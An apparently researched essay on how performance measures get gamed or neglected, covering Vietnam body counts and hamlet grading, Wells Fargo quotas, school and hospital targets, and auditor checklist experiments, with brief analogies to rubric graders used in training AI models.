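Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks, rejects the two usual criticisms of the Vietnam War body count, that it was inaccurate and that it was the wrong thing to count. On accuracy, he argues that the largest share of the counted dead came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more careful than on infantry patrols, and that the overall estimates were probably wrong by no more than 15 or 20%. On the choice of measure, he points out that much of the war was against large, well-equipped units, so their losses mattered, and that Westmoreland's headquarters collected more than 180 different measures. In his account, the decisive error was that American leaders badly underestimated how many casualties North Vietnam would accept and how well it could limit them by declining to fight.

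Daddis also calls it an inaccurate simplification to say that the army relied on body counts alone. This is only partly independent support, since Askonas takes most of his details from Daddis's work.

Moïse agrees that the overall total was not far off but gives a different reason. Troops could seldom inspect the ground after shelling or bombing, the enemy carried away many of its dead, and disease killed others out of sight. These uncounted deaths roughly balanced the ones that officers invented. If Moïse is right, the total was accurate only by coincidence. Nothing made the two errors cancel within a single battalion, and the battalion's figure was the one that affected its commander's career.

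Headquarters was also less realistic about the size of the enemy force. In 1967 its analysts found that they had been seriously undercounting guerrillas, militia and political workers. Westmoreland, worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, blocked the correction. Headquarters then dropped the militia and political workers from the total, which fell from 295,840 in September to 235,852 in October. On the eve of the Tet Offensive, the communists' nationwide attack of January 1968, it listed 55,744 North Vietnamese regular troops in the South. By July it had raised its figure for January to 93,501. Moïse thinks that an honest count might have led commanders to take warnings of the offensive more seriously. Senior officers therefore gamed the count of enemy forces that attrition was meant to reduce, whereas Askonas's account implies that the gaming was confined to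 the battlefield.

Askonas concedes that the body count did serious harm in the field. Officers usually held a command for six or twelve months, too short to show results from rebuilding villages or winning support for the government. The body count was the one number they could reliably change, so they pursued the enemy at the expense of political work. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. The gap suggests that many of the dead were unarmed or that troops counted some of them twice. Officials working to win over the villages were furious at the damage, but the army promoted the division's commander. Dell and Querubin cite research by Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that similar incentives in Colombia led soldiers to kill more civilians.

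The dissent therefore answers the claim that headquarters looked only at the body count, but it doesn't answer Baker's point that rewarding an informative measure can still be a mistake. Askonas comes close to making the same point by suggesting that the count would have stayed useful if headquarters could have collected it in secret.

Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, adapt Baker's model to armies. They assume that soldiers don't slack, so a commander uses every resource available and the measure affects only where those resources go. Some commanders pursue victory whatever the measure, but those who cannot see how their actions affect the outcome, or have no outside reason to care about it, pursue the measure. The size of the reward doesn't matter for this second group, because with fixed resources and no other motive, a medal or a good report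 redirects their whole effort as completely as a fortune would. The prediction that harm grows with the strength of the reward therefore depends on the worker having some other reason to hold back, such as fatigue or concern for the neglected task.

### Grading villages

The United States also tried to measure political control directly. Its Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, graded nearly 12,000 hamlets. In an A hamlet, the South Vietnamese government had all but removed the Viet Cong and provided services such as schools and health care. The Viet Cong dominated an E hamlet at night, and government programmes had little effect there even by day. A separate category covered hamlets the Viet Cong controlled outright.

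By Moïse's figures, the share of hamlets in the top three of these grades rose from about 40% in January 1967 to 81% at the beginning of 1970. Fewer than 4% had reached grade A, because the policy by then was to establish at least superficial control in as many places as possible before strengthening it anywhere. Officers whose careers benefited from good grades often influenced them, and some hamlets under full Viet Cong control were missing from the government's lists. Moïse still thinks the system was probably more realistic than the body count.

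At first, American district advisers assigned the grades by judgement. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match actual conditions, so the government hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. From July 1969, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about each hamlet and a computer worked out the grade.

The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it started by treating the five grades from A to E as equally likely, then updated their probabilities with each answer using Bayes's rule, a standard formula for revising probabilities. It gave an A five points, a B four, and so on down to one for an E, and averaged the points according to the probabilities. If a hamlet had a 62% chance of being an A, 30% of being a B and 8% of being a C, its average was 4.54, which the computer rounded up to 5, an A. At 58%, 30% and 12%,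 the average was 4.46, which rounded down to 4, a B. The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall grade, which military planners saw without the unrounded averages.

### Bombing by a rounded score

Air force planners used the grade as one factor in deciding where to bomb. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, realised that the rounding had created a natural experiment, in which a rule divides places almost as if by chance. They rebuilt the lost decimals from old computer tapes and from probability tables in an uncatalogued military collection, then compared hamlets that had barely missed a grade with hamlets that had barely reached it.

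The two groups were similar beforehand. Over the next three months, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for those just below a threshold than for those just above, against an average of 28%. The difference did not appear in 1969, when the computer calculated the grades but nobody sent them to planners. Dell and Querubin also found no immediate difference in ground or naval operations, so they attribute what followed mainly to the bombing.

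They used these small differences to estimate the effect of going from no bombing to the average amount over the rest of the American involvement:

| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
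| Local government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Participation in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

Bombing near villages thus strengthened the insurgency it was meant to weaken. The damage also showed up in the next quarter's answers, which lowered the hamlet's grade and made further bombing more likely.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The 95% range for guerrilla squads, calculated from the standard error, is about 5 to 49 points. Falling below a threshold raised bombing over the rest of the war by only 4.4 points, but the table describes a change of 26 points, so the estimates rely on the assumption that an increase six times as large does about six times as much harm. The estimates also apply to places that planners bombed because of a low grade, not to places where planners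 had good intelligence about a target. Most of the outcomes come from the same questionnaires as the grades, although military records and opinion surveys show similar patterns.

The experiment tests the effects of a policy guided by a score. It does not test the McNamara fallacy, because Dell and Querubin did not compare commanders who used measures with commanders who relied on judgement. Bombing villages might have backfired just as badly if planners had chosen the targets by intuition. The score fell when security got worse, as a good measure should, but planners treated the fall as a reason to bomb again. The failure was in this rule for acting on the score, and a more accurate score would not have corrected it.

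Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between US Army and Marine Corps commands, which bears more directly on the question of what to measure. The army favoured body counts, ammunition fired and the ratio of enemy to American dead. The marines tracked their work with villages, including building schools, providing medical care and training local militias. Hamlets just inside the marines' area had better education and health care, fewer Viet Cong attacks and less armed Viet Cong presence, although the Viet Cong's political branch was about as active on both sides. But the marines chose their measures to suit a different way of fighting, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the measures from that of the strategy.

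### Wells Fargo's sales quotas

Managers at Wells Fargo, a large American bank, set sales goals for branch staff and tracked cross-selling, meaning how many accounts and services each customer household held. The idea was that customers who use a bank for more things are more loyal and more profitable.

According to a September 2016 consent order from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, employees had opened deposit accounts without customers' knowledge and briefly moved the customers' money into them to make the accounts count towards the sales goals. They had also applied for credit cards in customers' names and signed people up for online banking with invented email addresses. The bank's own analysis found 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over such practices, but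 it kept the sales goals that encouraged this conduct until after the order.

In a February 2020 settlement, under which the bank paid $3 billion to resolve criminal and civil investigations, the US Department of Justice dated the misconduct from 2002 to 2016. It found that senior managers in the branch business knew of the practices by 2002 and that people inside the bank called them "gaming". The misconduct may have lasted fourteen years partly because the false accounts also improved the cross-selling figures the bank presented to investors, so the managers who could have stopped it benefited from the same number.

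Most of these accounts were plain gaming. Neglect looks different, as an incident from Vietnam shows. According to a South Vietnamese naval officer's memoir, cited by Moïse, American advisers began in 1964 to judge coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. The patrols moved to crowded fishing waters, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from places where they were more likely to find the Viet Cong. Because every search was real, an inspector who checked the patrols' logbooks would have found nothing wrong, whereas a bank inspector could have exposed the false accounts by telephoning a sample of customers.

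Many army commanders in Vietnam both gamed the body count and misdirected their effort. Inventing 250 bodies was gaming, while spending a six-month command on pursuit instead of work in the villages was misdirected effort. Better counting would have reduced only the gaming. The bank had both problems too, since the Justice Department found that employees had sold customers products that the customers agreed to but did not need.

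### The cases that people remember

Detailed histories like these reveal mechanisms well because they show who supplied the number, who was judged by it and what else those people could have done with their time. Some also record the conversation in which a superior asked for an invented figure. They also show that professional pride is not enough to prevent false reports, since the officers in the War College study made them while still believing strongly in their code of honour.

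Case histories cannot show how often measurement does harm. Suppose 1,000 organisations reward staff for a number and 20 of them end in scandal. Case studies will be written about those 20, whether the other 980 improved or quietly got worse. Critics of measurement picked their examples because they ended badly. Allied commanders in Normandy relied on numbers too, and Blanken and Lepore use the Second World War as their example of a conflict in which simple measures served well, because commanders understood how their actions contributed to victory and wanted it themselves. To estimate how many organisations stop at the first of Yankelovich's four steps, researchers would have to choose a group of organisations before anyone knew how they turned out.

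## Targets in schools and hospitals

School districts and health services keep records on everyone they serve, so researchers can study a target's effects across a whole city or country, not just in places where there was a scandal. Campbell's law predicts that pressure on a measure will corrupt both the figures and the work behind them. Researchers have found many cases of both kinds of corruption in schools and hospitals, but they have also found some targets that raised pupils' adult earnings and others that reduced deaths.

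### High-stakes tests in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago's public schools attached new consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, which their pupils already took every year. Schools with low reading scores went on probation and risked a forced reorganisation. Pupils in certain grades had to reach minimum scores in reading and maths to move up a grade.

*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2005) uses pupils' records to compare Chicago's scores after the change with the district's earlier trend and with scores in other large midwestern cities. Reading and maths scores rose by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of 0.25 would move a pupil in the middle of the group ahead of about 60% of it. Illinois also ran its own test, whose results had much smaller consequences for Chicago's schools. Younger pupils' scores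 on that test did not rise beyond their earlier trend.

Researchers call this pattern score inflation. Jacob examined the answers question by question and traced the gains to skills specific to the Iowa test and to greater effort by pupils. Coaching for one test breaks no rule, but it is a mild form of gaming because it raises scores more than the learning they are meant to measure. The state test may understate how much pupils learned, since they have little reason to try hard on a test that doesn't affect them.

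Jacob also found that teachers shifted time away from science and social studies, neglecting subjects that carried no consequences. Schools placed more pupils in special education, where their scores did not count towards the school's results, and held more pupils back a year before they reached the grades that required minimum scores.

A pass mark also influences which pupils get attention. If a district judges a school by how many pupils pass, the school gains nothing when a very weak pupil improves but still fails, or when a strong pupil improves further. In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) compared Chicago pupils tested soon after the 1996 reform, and after a federal reform in 2002, with earlier pupils with similar starting scores. Pupils in the middle of the range improved in both subjects. The weakest improved in neither, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed.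 The weakest pupils lost out because schools were judged by how many passed, so a more accurate test would not have helped them.

### Teachers who changed the answers

Some Chicago teachers altered their pupils' answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) searched for this cheating in the Iowa test answers of pupils in grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000. They looked for two signs in the same classroom. The first was a jump in scores followed by very little growth, or a fall, the next year. Altering an answer sheet teaches pupils nothing, so it would not help them on the next year's test. The second was an odd pattern of answers, such as an identical run on many sheets, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

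Either sign can arise by chance, so Jacob and Levitt counted the classrooms with both and subtracted the number expected by chance. Suppose that 5% of classrooms with ordinary answers show the jump in scores, and 6% of classrooms without the jump show odd answers. If the two signs are unrelated in honest classrooms, about 3 classrooms in 1,000 should have both. If 45 in 1,000 have both, chance doesn't explain about 42 of them. In the real data, the excess was about 200 classrooms a year, or 4 to 5% of the total.

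That figure is probably a minimum. The method cannot detect a teacher who gives extra time, and when Jacob and Levitt tested it on answer sheets they had altered themselves, it missed many cases of moderate tampering. The classrooms it flagged look like real cases. Their pupils lost most of the gain the following year, whereas pupils with equally large gains and ordinary answer patterns kept most of theirs. In 2002 the district let Jacob and Levitt choose more than 100 classrooms for a supervised retest, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003). Scores in the suspect classrooms fell by more than a year's normal progress, while scores in classrooms with large but unsuspicious gains held up.

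After the 1996 reform, cheating rose sharply in classrooms with many low achievers and did not rise in the others. It was also less common in classrooms where the district excluded more pupils' scores from its official results. Teachers therefore cheated most where they had the most to gain under the new rules, which fits the economic prediction that harm grows with the strength of the reward. Even then, the method detected no cheating in about 95% of classrooms.

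### No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every American state to test pupils annually in reading and maths, publish the results and reward or penalise schools for them. Many states already had such a system, so the law changed much less there. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, Dee and Jacob (2010) compared score trends in those states with trends in states where the system was new. They used scores from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test given to a sample of pupils across the country. Schools are not rewarded or penalised for its results, so teachers have little reason to coach for it.

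By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, close to the size of the Chicago gains but on a test that nobody was rewarded for. Dee and Jacob found the largest gains among disadvantaged pupils. The maths result is good evidence of real learning, provided that the two groups of states would otherwise have kept to their earlier trends. Dee and Jacob found no improvement in reading, even though schools had shifted teaching time towards both subjects, so a reward can increase the time spent on a task without improving the results.

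### Earnings in Texas

Any test score is a proxy for what schools are meant to achieve. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed 887,713 Texas pupils who entered high school in the second half of the 1990s until they were about 25. Texas rated each high school by the share of pupils who passed tenth-grade exams, using the lowest share among the school's main ethnic and income groups. The lowest rating, Low-Performing, could lead to dismissals or closure. A higher rating, Recognized, brought prestige and sometimes a small bonus.

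The pass rate needed to avoid the lowest rating rose by five percentage points a year, from 25% in 1995 to 50% in 2000. A school could therefore be safe one year and at risk the next with much the same pupils. Deming and colleagues predicted each school's results from its pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores, then compared year groups under pressure with safe year groups at the same school. The effects fell almost entirely on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam:

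| Outcome for pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam | Average | School at risk of the lowest rating | School within reach of the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | 40% | +4.7 points | No clear change |
| Newly placed in special education | 2% | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Maths courses passed, out of four | 1.33 | +0.07 | −0.11 |
| Attended a four-year college | 10% | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
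| Earned a bachelor's degree | 5% | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at 25 | $14,000 | +$298 | −$748 |

The same exam in the same state helped weak pupils in one group of schools and harmed them in another. Deming and colleagues explain the difference by what each school had to do to change its rating. Schools at risk of the lowest rating had about 212 pupils in a year group, and only 56% had passed eighth-grade maths. To avoid that rating, these schools had to improve the results of many pupils, and they appear to have added staff, particularly to remedial classes. Schools within reach of the higher rating had about 114 pupils in a year group, of whom 84% had passed. A few pupils could decide these schools' rating, and the scores of pupils in special education did not count.

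Moving a weak pupil into special education was gaming, because it raised the school's rating without teaching anyone anything. It also damaged the pupil's education, because special education pupils did not have to pass the exam to graduate and may have taken easier courses. When Deming and colleagues adjusted for special education status, the estimated long-term harm disappeared. This does not prove that reclassification caused the harm, since the reclassified pupils may have differed in other ways. But the harm was also greater in schools that needed to move only a few pupils to raise their rating.

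The tenth-grade exam tested roughly eighth-grade material, but pupils in the at-risk schools went on to pass more advanced maths courses, such as algebra II. Adjusting for those courses reduces the effects on degrees and earnings almost to zero. Basic and later maths seem to have been complements, so rewarding basic maths also improved the maths pupils did later.

As a check, Deming and colleagues looked at cases where a weak group would have put a school at risk but was too small to count towards its rating. They found effects near zero. However, they compared more pressure with less within a single system, so their results don't show whether Texas pupils were better off than they would have been with no ratings. The state's rising pass rates don't show this either, because the exam got easier between 1995 and 1998.

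### Waiting times in England

From 2001 the British government gave each hospital and ambulance organisation in England's National Health Service between zero and three stars, largely for meeting targets on waiting times. Managers of organisations with no stars could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) used official statistics and inspectors' reports to judge the system's effects.

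The reported improvements were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by spring 2004 5.3% did, even though more people were coming. The inspectors also found several kinds of gaming. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the eight-minute target for life-threatening calls. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours were counted only from when they came inside. Government auditors made spot checks at 41 hospital organisations and found that three had deliberately misreported their waiting lists.

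One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The hospital did see new patients sooner, so its failure was neglect of follow-up care.

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could say how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because the government had not audited the figures systematically. Propper and colleagues (2010) got around this problem in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* by comparing England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but no such regime of public ratings and dismissals. Waits for planned operations fell in England relative to Scotland. They found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored care or sent patients home in worse health, so harm like that at the eye hospital was evidently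 not widespread.

Under the four-hour rule in emergency departments, many patients left in the last few minutes before the limit, and critics often treat that spike as proof of gaming. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated how waiting times would have been distributed without the target and used the difference to identify its effects. To meet the limit, doctors admitted more patients to hospital wards, which stopped the clock, but deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the patients affected. The researchers attribute the fall to faster treatment rather than the extra admissions because faster treatment better explains how the benefits varied with the type of patient and the level of crowding. Their evidence on the mechanism is indirect, but misrecorded waiting times could not have produced the fall in deaths.

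### Paying family doctors for quality

In 2004 the United Kingdom began paying family doctors according to 146 indicators, most of them measures of clinical care such as checking the blood pressure of patients with diabetes. The scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, provided up to about a quarter of a practice's income. It was unusually well suited to testing whether doctors neglect care that earns no payment, because their computers recorded that care too.

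Doran and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Financial Incentives on Incentivised and Non-Incentivised Clinical Activities*, examined 148 English practices with about 650,000 patients. They chose 23 activities that the scheme rewarded and 19 that it did not. For each activity, they projected the trend from the three years before the scheme was settled and compared the projection with what happened.

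In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities improved faster than before. They then levelled off, and by the third year only 14 were still above their projected level. The unrewarded activities showed no overall change in the first year, but by the third they had fallen significantly below projection. The shortfall was small, and unrewarded care was still better in 2007 than in 2001. Neglect here meant slower improvement, which was noticeable only by comparison with the earlier trend. The result assumes that this trend would have continued, but activities that are already common have less room to improve.

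Some of the harm was harder to measure. *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England* (Campbell and colleagues, 2009) found that patients became less likely to see their usual doctor once the scheme began, and this did not recover. Practices may have reorganised their appointments to complete the rewarded checks, and so weakened the relationship between patient and doctor, which no indicator covered.

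In 2014 the government stopped paying practices in England for a number of indicators. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin et al., 2018) tracked 12 of these indicators in 2,819 practices, alongside six that still earned money. Recorded performance dropped at once on the 12 and barely changed on the six. The largest fall, of 62 percentage points, was in records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure. Doctors enter this advice by hand, so they may have kept giving it without recording it, or they may earlier have ticked the box after a few perfunctory words. Laboratory results enter the record automatically, and indicators based on them fell much less, with thyroid tests, for example, down about 12 percentage points. These smaller falls probably reflect a real loss of care.

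Better scores on care do not guarantee better health. *Long-Term Evidence for the Effect of Pay-for-Performance in Primary Care on Mortality in the UK* (Ryan and colleagues, 2016) compared British death rates with a weighted average of those in other rich countries and found no significant reduction from paying primary care practices for performance. *Reduced Mortality with Hospital Pay for Performance in England* (Sutton and colleagues, 2012) found that death rates for three rewarded conditions in north-west England fell by 1.3 percentage points more than expected during the first 18 months of a hospital bonus scheme. *Long-Term Effect of Hospital Pay for Performance on Mortality in England* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2014) looked at the same hospitals again and found that this advantage had gone.

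### The surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams to go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For instance, they confirm who the patient is and which operation is planned, and count the sponges and instruments afterwards. Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, following 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

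Ontario then made hospitals report publicly how often they used the checklist, and nearly all reported very high compliance. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 of the province's hospitals in the three months before each adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

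The first study may have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements could have contributed to the fall in deaths, as could people's tendency to take more care when researchers are watching. Most of the fall also came from the study's four hospitals in poorer countries. At the four in richer countries, one of them in Toronto, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that chance could explain. Ontario's results rule out a halving of deaths, but are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 20% in the odds of death to a slight increase.

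Many Ontario teams may instead have ticked the boxes without holding the conversation. Urbach and colleagues had no observers in the operating rooms, so their data can't show whether this happened. Levy and colleagues (2012) did have observers for *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, a study at a children's hospital in Houston. The hospital's records showed that teams had completed the part of the checklist before the first cut in all 142 operations. But the observers never saw a team carry out every item, and the average was 4 of 13. This is a clear case of gaming, though it need not have involved any intent to deceive. A nurse may tick the whole list because a tick has come to mean that the operation can start.

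The first study, by contrast, tracked six safety steps directly. Teams performed all six in 34% of operations before the checklist and 57% afterwards, so behaviour changed, though compliance was far from complete. A later programme in South Carolina also focused on training and coaching instead of public reporting. Haynes and colleagues (2017) report in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-Based Surgical Safety Collaborative* that the death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the state's other hospitals. Hospitals that complete a voluntary programme may have been improving anyway. Still, checklists probably help teams that use them, and a high compliance rate is probably poor evidence that a team is using one.

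### When targets bring real improvement

Gaming was more common where it was easier. Changing a child's answers is plainly dishonest, and Jacob and Levitt detected it in about one classroom in twenty. Ticking a box takes a second and seems harmless, and it was routine in the Houston operating rooms. Reclassifying a pupil fell between the two, since it was an official decision the school could defend. In both the classrooms and the operating rooms, the people under pressure also made the records used to judge them. No single rate of gaming describes all these settings, and most of the available figures count only the cases investigators could detect.

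Most of the studies that looked for neglect found it, usually as a small loss spread over many people. The average loss can be small even when some people are badly harmed, as the eye patients were. Where researchers found no neglect, as in the comparison of England with Scotland, hospitals had received more money during the same period and may not have had to take time from other work. That fits the prediction that tasks compete most when resources are fixed.

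The evidence of real improvement was most convincing where the target could not easily be met by a trick and the measured work was either close to the goal itself or a step towards it. In the large Texas schools, for example, too many pupils were failing for the schools to reclassify them all. Prompt emergency treatment is close to the goal, and basic maths is a step towards algebra. Many medical indicators are further from the goal. *The Effects of Pay-for-Performance Programs on Health, Health Care Use, and Processes of Care* (Mendelson and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 69 studies and found some evidence that payment improves the care doctors are paid to give, at least in the short term, but no consistent evidence that it improves patients' health.

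This research barely addresses surrogation, because administrative records show what teachers and doctors did, not what they believed. The closest thing to a test is the withdrawal of payments in 2014. It points against surrogation, because doctors who had mistaken the indicators for good care would have had no reason to stop pursuing them when the payments ended.

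## Experiments with auditors and managers

Experiments can show more about how measures affect thinking than school and hospital records do, because a researcher can give two groups the same case and vary only whether they use a checklist or how they earn a bonus. Accounting researchers have run many such experiments, often with practising auditors. Several found that a checklist can change a judgement even when there is no reward for completing it.

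### What auditors judge and what they record

Judging whether a company's accounts give a fair picture partly involves questions with no exact answer, such as how likely its managers are to be lying. Early in an audit, the team assesses the risk of fraud to decide how hard to look for it. *An examination of the factors that influence an auditor's decision* (Hayes, 2006) cites a survey of audit partners which concluded that fraud is too rare for auditors to learn much from experience.

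Checklists can make up for some of that missing experience. *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness Of SAS No. 99* (Moyes, 2007) reports that one US auditing standard contains 42 warning signs, or red flags, up from 25 in its predecessor. Firms turn such signs into questionnaires. *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* (Wood) explains that these are meant to make judgements more consistent and efficient, especially among less senior staff. An auditor with a few years' experience commonly makes the first assessment of fraud risk, which a manager and a partner then review.

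A completed list also protects the firm. Hayes points out that thorough documentation may help an auditor's defence in a lawsuit, a motive that language models lack. Firms also have reason to document each step because inspectors work largely from the audit file, where they can easily spot a missing step but not a lack of thought. When the European Commission consulted businesses about auditing in 2010, some complained that auditors were concentrating on checklists to satisfy inspectors and that the audit was degenerating into a review of compliance with accounting rules. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) cites this complaint as a reason for its experiment, though the complaint is the opinion of people who deal with auditors, not a measurement of audit quality.

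Auditors have two roles in the comparison with AI. An auditor who checks a company's accounts is the verifier. When an inspector checks the auditor's file, the auditor is in the position of the trained model, and the file is the answer being scored. In the checklist experiments, auditors acted as verifiers, so the results are better evidence about graders who use rubrics than about the models those graders help to train.

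### Fraud checklists

In an experiment published in 1989, Karen Pincus asked auditors to assess the risk of fraud and gave some of them a red-flag questionnaire. Hayes reports that the questionnaire made auditors more thorough and consistent in collecting information. But according to Wood, in a case with fraud, the auditors who used it rated the risk lower than those who didn't, and in a case without fraud it made no significant difference. Pincus suggested that auditors without the questionnaire had concentrated on the bad signs, while the others had balanced them against neutral and reassuring ones.

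Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, asked 69 auditors to assess the risk and then plan the audit in a case of real fraud that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued. Some had a standard risk checklist, and some had a standard audit programme (a ready-made list of procedures). Auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower than those without it, although the fraud was real. Those with the standard programme planned less effective procedures, judged against a benchmark that an expert panel had approved, and were no more willing to consult fraud specialists. Auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better procedures, but they were more willing to consult a specialist. A checklist that lowers the risk rating might therefore also make auditors less likely to ask for help.

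Wood's explanation is that irrelevant facts dilute the relevant ones. An auditor may judge the risk of fraud by comparing a company with a mental picture of a typical fraudulent one. A cancelled staff holiday isn't evidence for or against fraud, but the auditor takes it as slightly reassuring because it doesn't match the picture. A list of red flags makes the picture more definite and may encourage this matching.

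To test the idea, Wood recruited 140 auditors from the Big Four, the world's largest accounting firms, with an average of a little over three years' experience. Each read about a small textbook publisher and rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher). In the higher-risk version, managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals and the chief executive's family held several seats on the board. About half of the auditors completed a checklist of 19 red flags. About half read a version that included irrelevant facts, such as the loss of one of the company's 11 holidays.

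| Case | Average rating with checklist | Average rating without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, relevant facts only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| Higher risk, irrelevant facts added | 6.50 | 6.60 |
| Lower risk, relevant facts only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Lower risk, irrelevant facts added | 4.82 | 5.37 |

Averaged over the two companies, irrelevant facts lowered checklist users' ratings by 0.63 points. They raised the other auditors' ratings by 0.15 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Wood concludes that the checklist impaired judgement. The evidence is modest, because the difference between the groups is statistically significant only in a one-sided test of the predicted direction.

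The averages can also be read as more favourable to checklists. With relevant facts only, checklist users rated the higher-risk company almost a point higher than the other auditors did, whereas Pincus, and Asare and Wright, found the opposite. With irrelevant facts added, checklist users lost that advantage but did not do clearly worse than the others. They also distinguished more sharply between the two companies. Their ratings differed by 1.42 points with relevant facts only, against 0.46 for the other auditors, and by 1.68 against 1.23 with irrelevant facts added. Groups of 15 to 20 people are too small to establish that this advantage is real. But a risk assessment is meant to tell risky companies from safe ones, and an experiment with a single fraudulent company, like Asare and Wright's, cannot measure that.

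The effect of a checklist may also depend on who uses it. In *Cue usage in financial statement fraud risk assessments*, Jean-Lin Seow (2009) gave a fraud case to 107 company directors and 119 final-year accounting students in Singapore. The checklist covered only three of the six warning signs in the case. It helped students with little technical knowledge but made directors with extensive knowledge perform worse.

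An incomplete list can draw attention away from what it omits. In *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes* (2011), Poh-Sun Seow compared a computer aid that forced users to follow its procedure closely with a looser one. People using the stricter aid were worse at identifying items that it did not prompt them to consider. Memory may add to the problem, since *Auditors' memory for documented evidence* reports that auditors recognised items they had documented more often than items they had not. These effects resemble neglect, but they come from limited attention and memory and need no reward, so the multitask model, in which workers neglect one task because another pays, does not cover them.

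### A disclosure list and an unrelated judgement

Accounts can disclose everything the rules require and still rest on a dubious method. Van Rinsum and colleagues used this to test whether a checklist could influence a judgement to which it was irrelevant. They had 55 auditors from two offices of a Big Four firm in the Netherlands read two invented cases.

In the first case, a company had to decide how much value a patent had lost. One method valued the patent at €11 million and another at €9 million. Managers chose the lower figure, although they had used the other method two years earlier. The company therefore reported a loss of €3 million instead of €1 million. The managers had already missed their bonus that year, and the larger loss left less cost to report in later years. In the second case, a company began to report profit on a six-year construction project using its original estimate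 of the total cost, even though the first two years had cost more than planned.

About half of the auditors first completed a disclosure checklist extracted from a real one. For the patent, they marked whether the accounts stated details such as the size of the loss and the valuation method. The accounts contained every relevant item. All the auditors then rated the acceptability of each accounting method on an eleven-point scale.

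Auditors who used the checklist gave the patent method an average of 6.22, compared with 4.21 from the other auditors. For the construction project, the averages were 5.78 and 4.21. These differences are large, at about 0.97 and 0.85 standard deviations, but their exact size is uncertain because each group had fewer than 30 auditors. For the patent, the data are compatible with a true difference of about 0.9 to 3.1 points.

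The checklist had a stronger effect when the auditor's client was the company's management than when it was an independent audit committee, though the type of client made no significant difference overall. Van Rinsum and colleagues suggest that a satisfactory checklist gives auditors a respectable reason to accept what their client wants.

The auditors overlooked some of the disclosures and marked an average of 2.15 of the 14 patent items and 2.78 of the 11 construction items as missing. The number of gaps they found had no relation to their ratings. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a satisfactory list gave them an excuse for leniency, since auditors who found more gaps should then have been less lenient. Completing the list may have mattered more than its result. Van Rinsum and colleagues also propose that ticking boxes puts auditors into a less critical "compliance mode", which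 fits this finding better.

The researchers designed both cases to be ambiguous, so the experiment does not show that checklist users reached the wrong answer. But nothing on the checklist could justify a change in the ratings. A developer who asks a rubric grader to tick off a series of items and then give an overall mark has reason to test for the same effect.

### When checklists help

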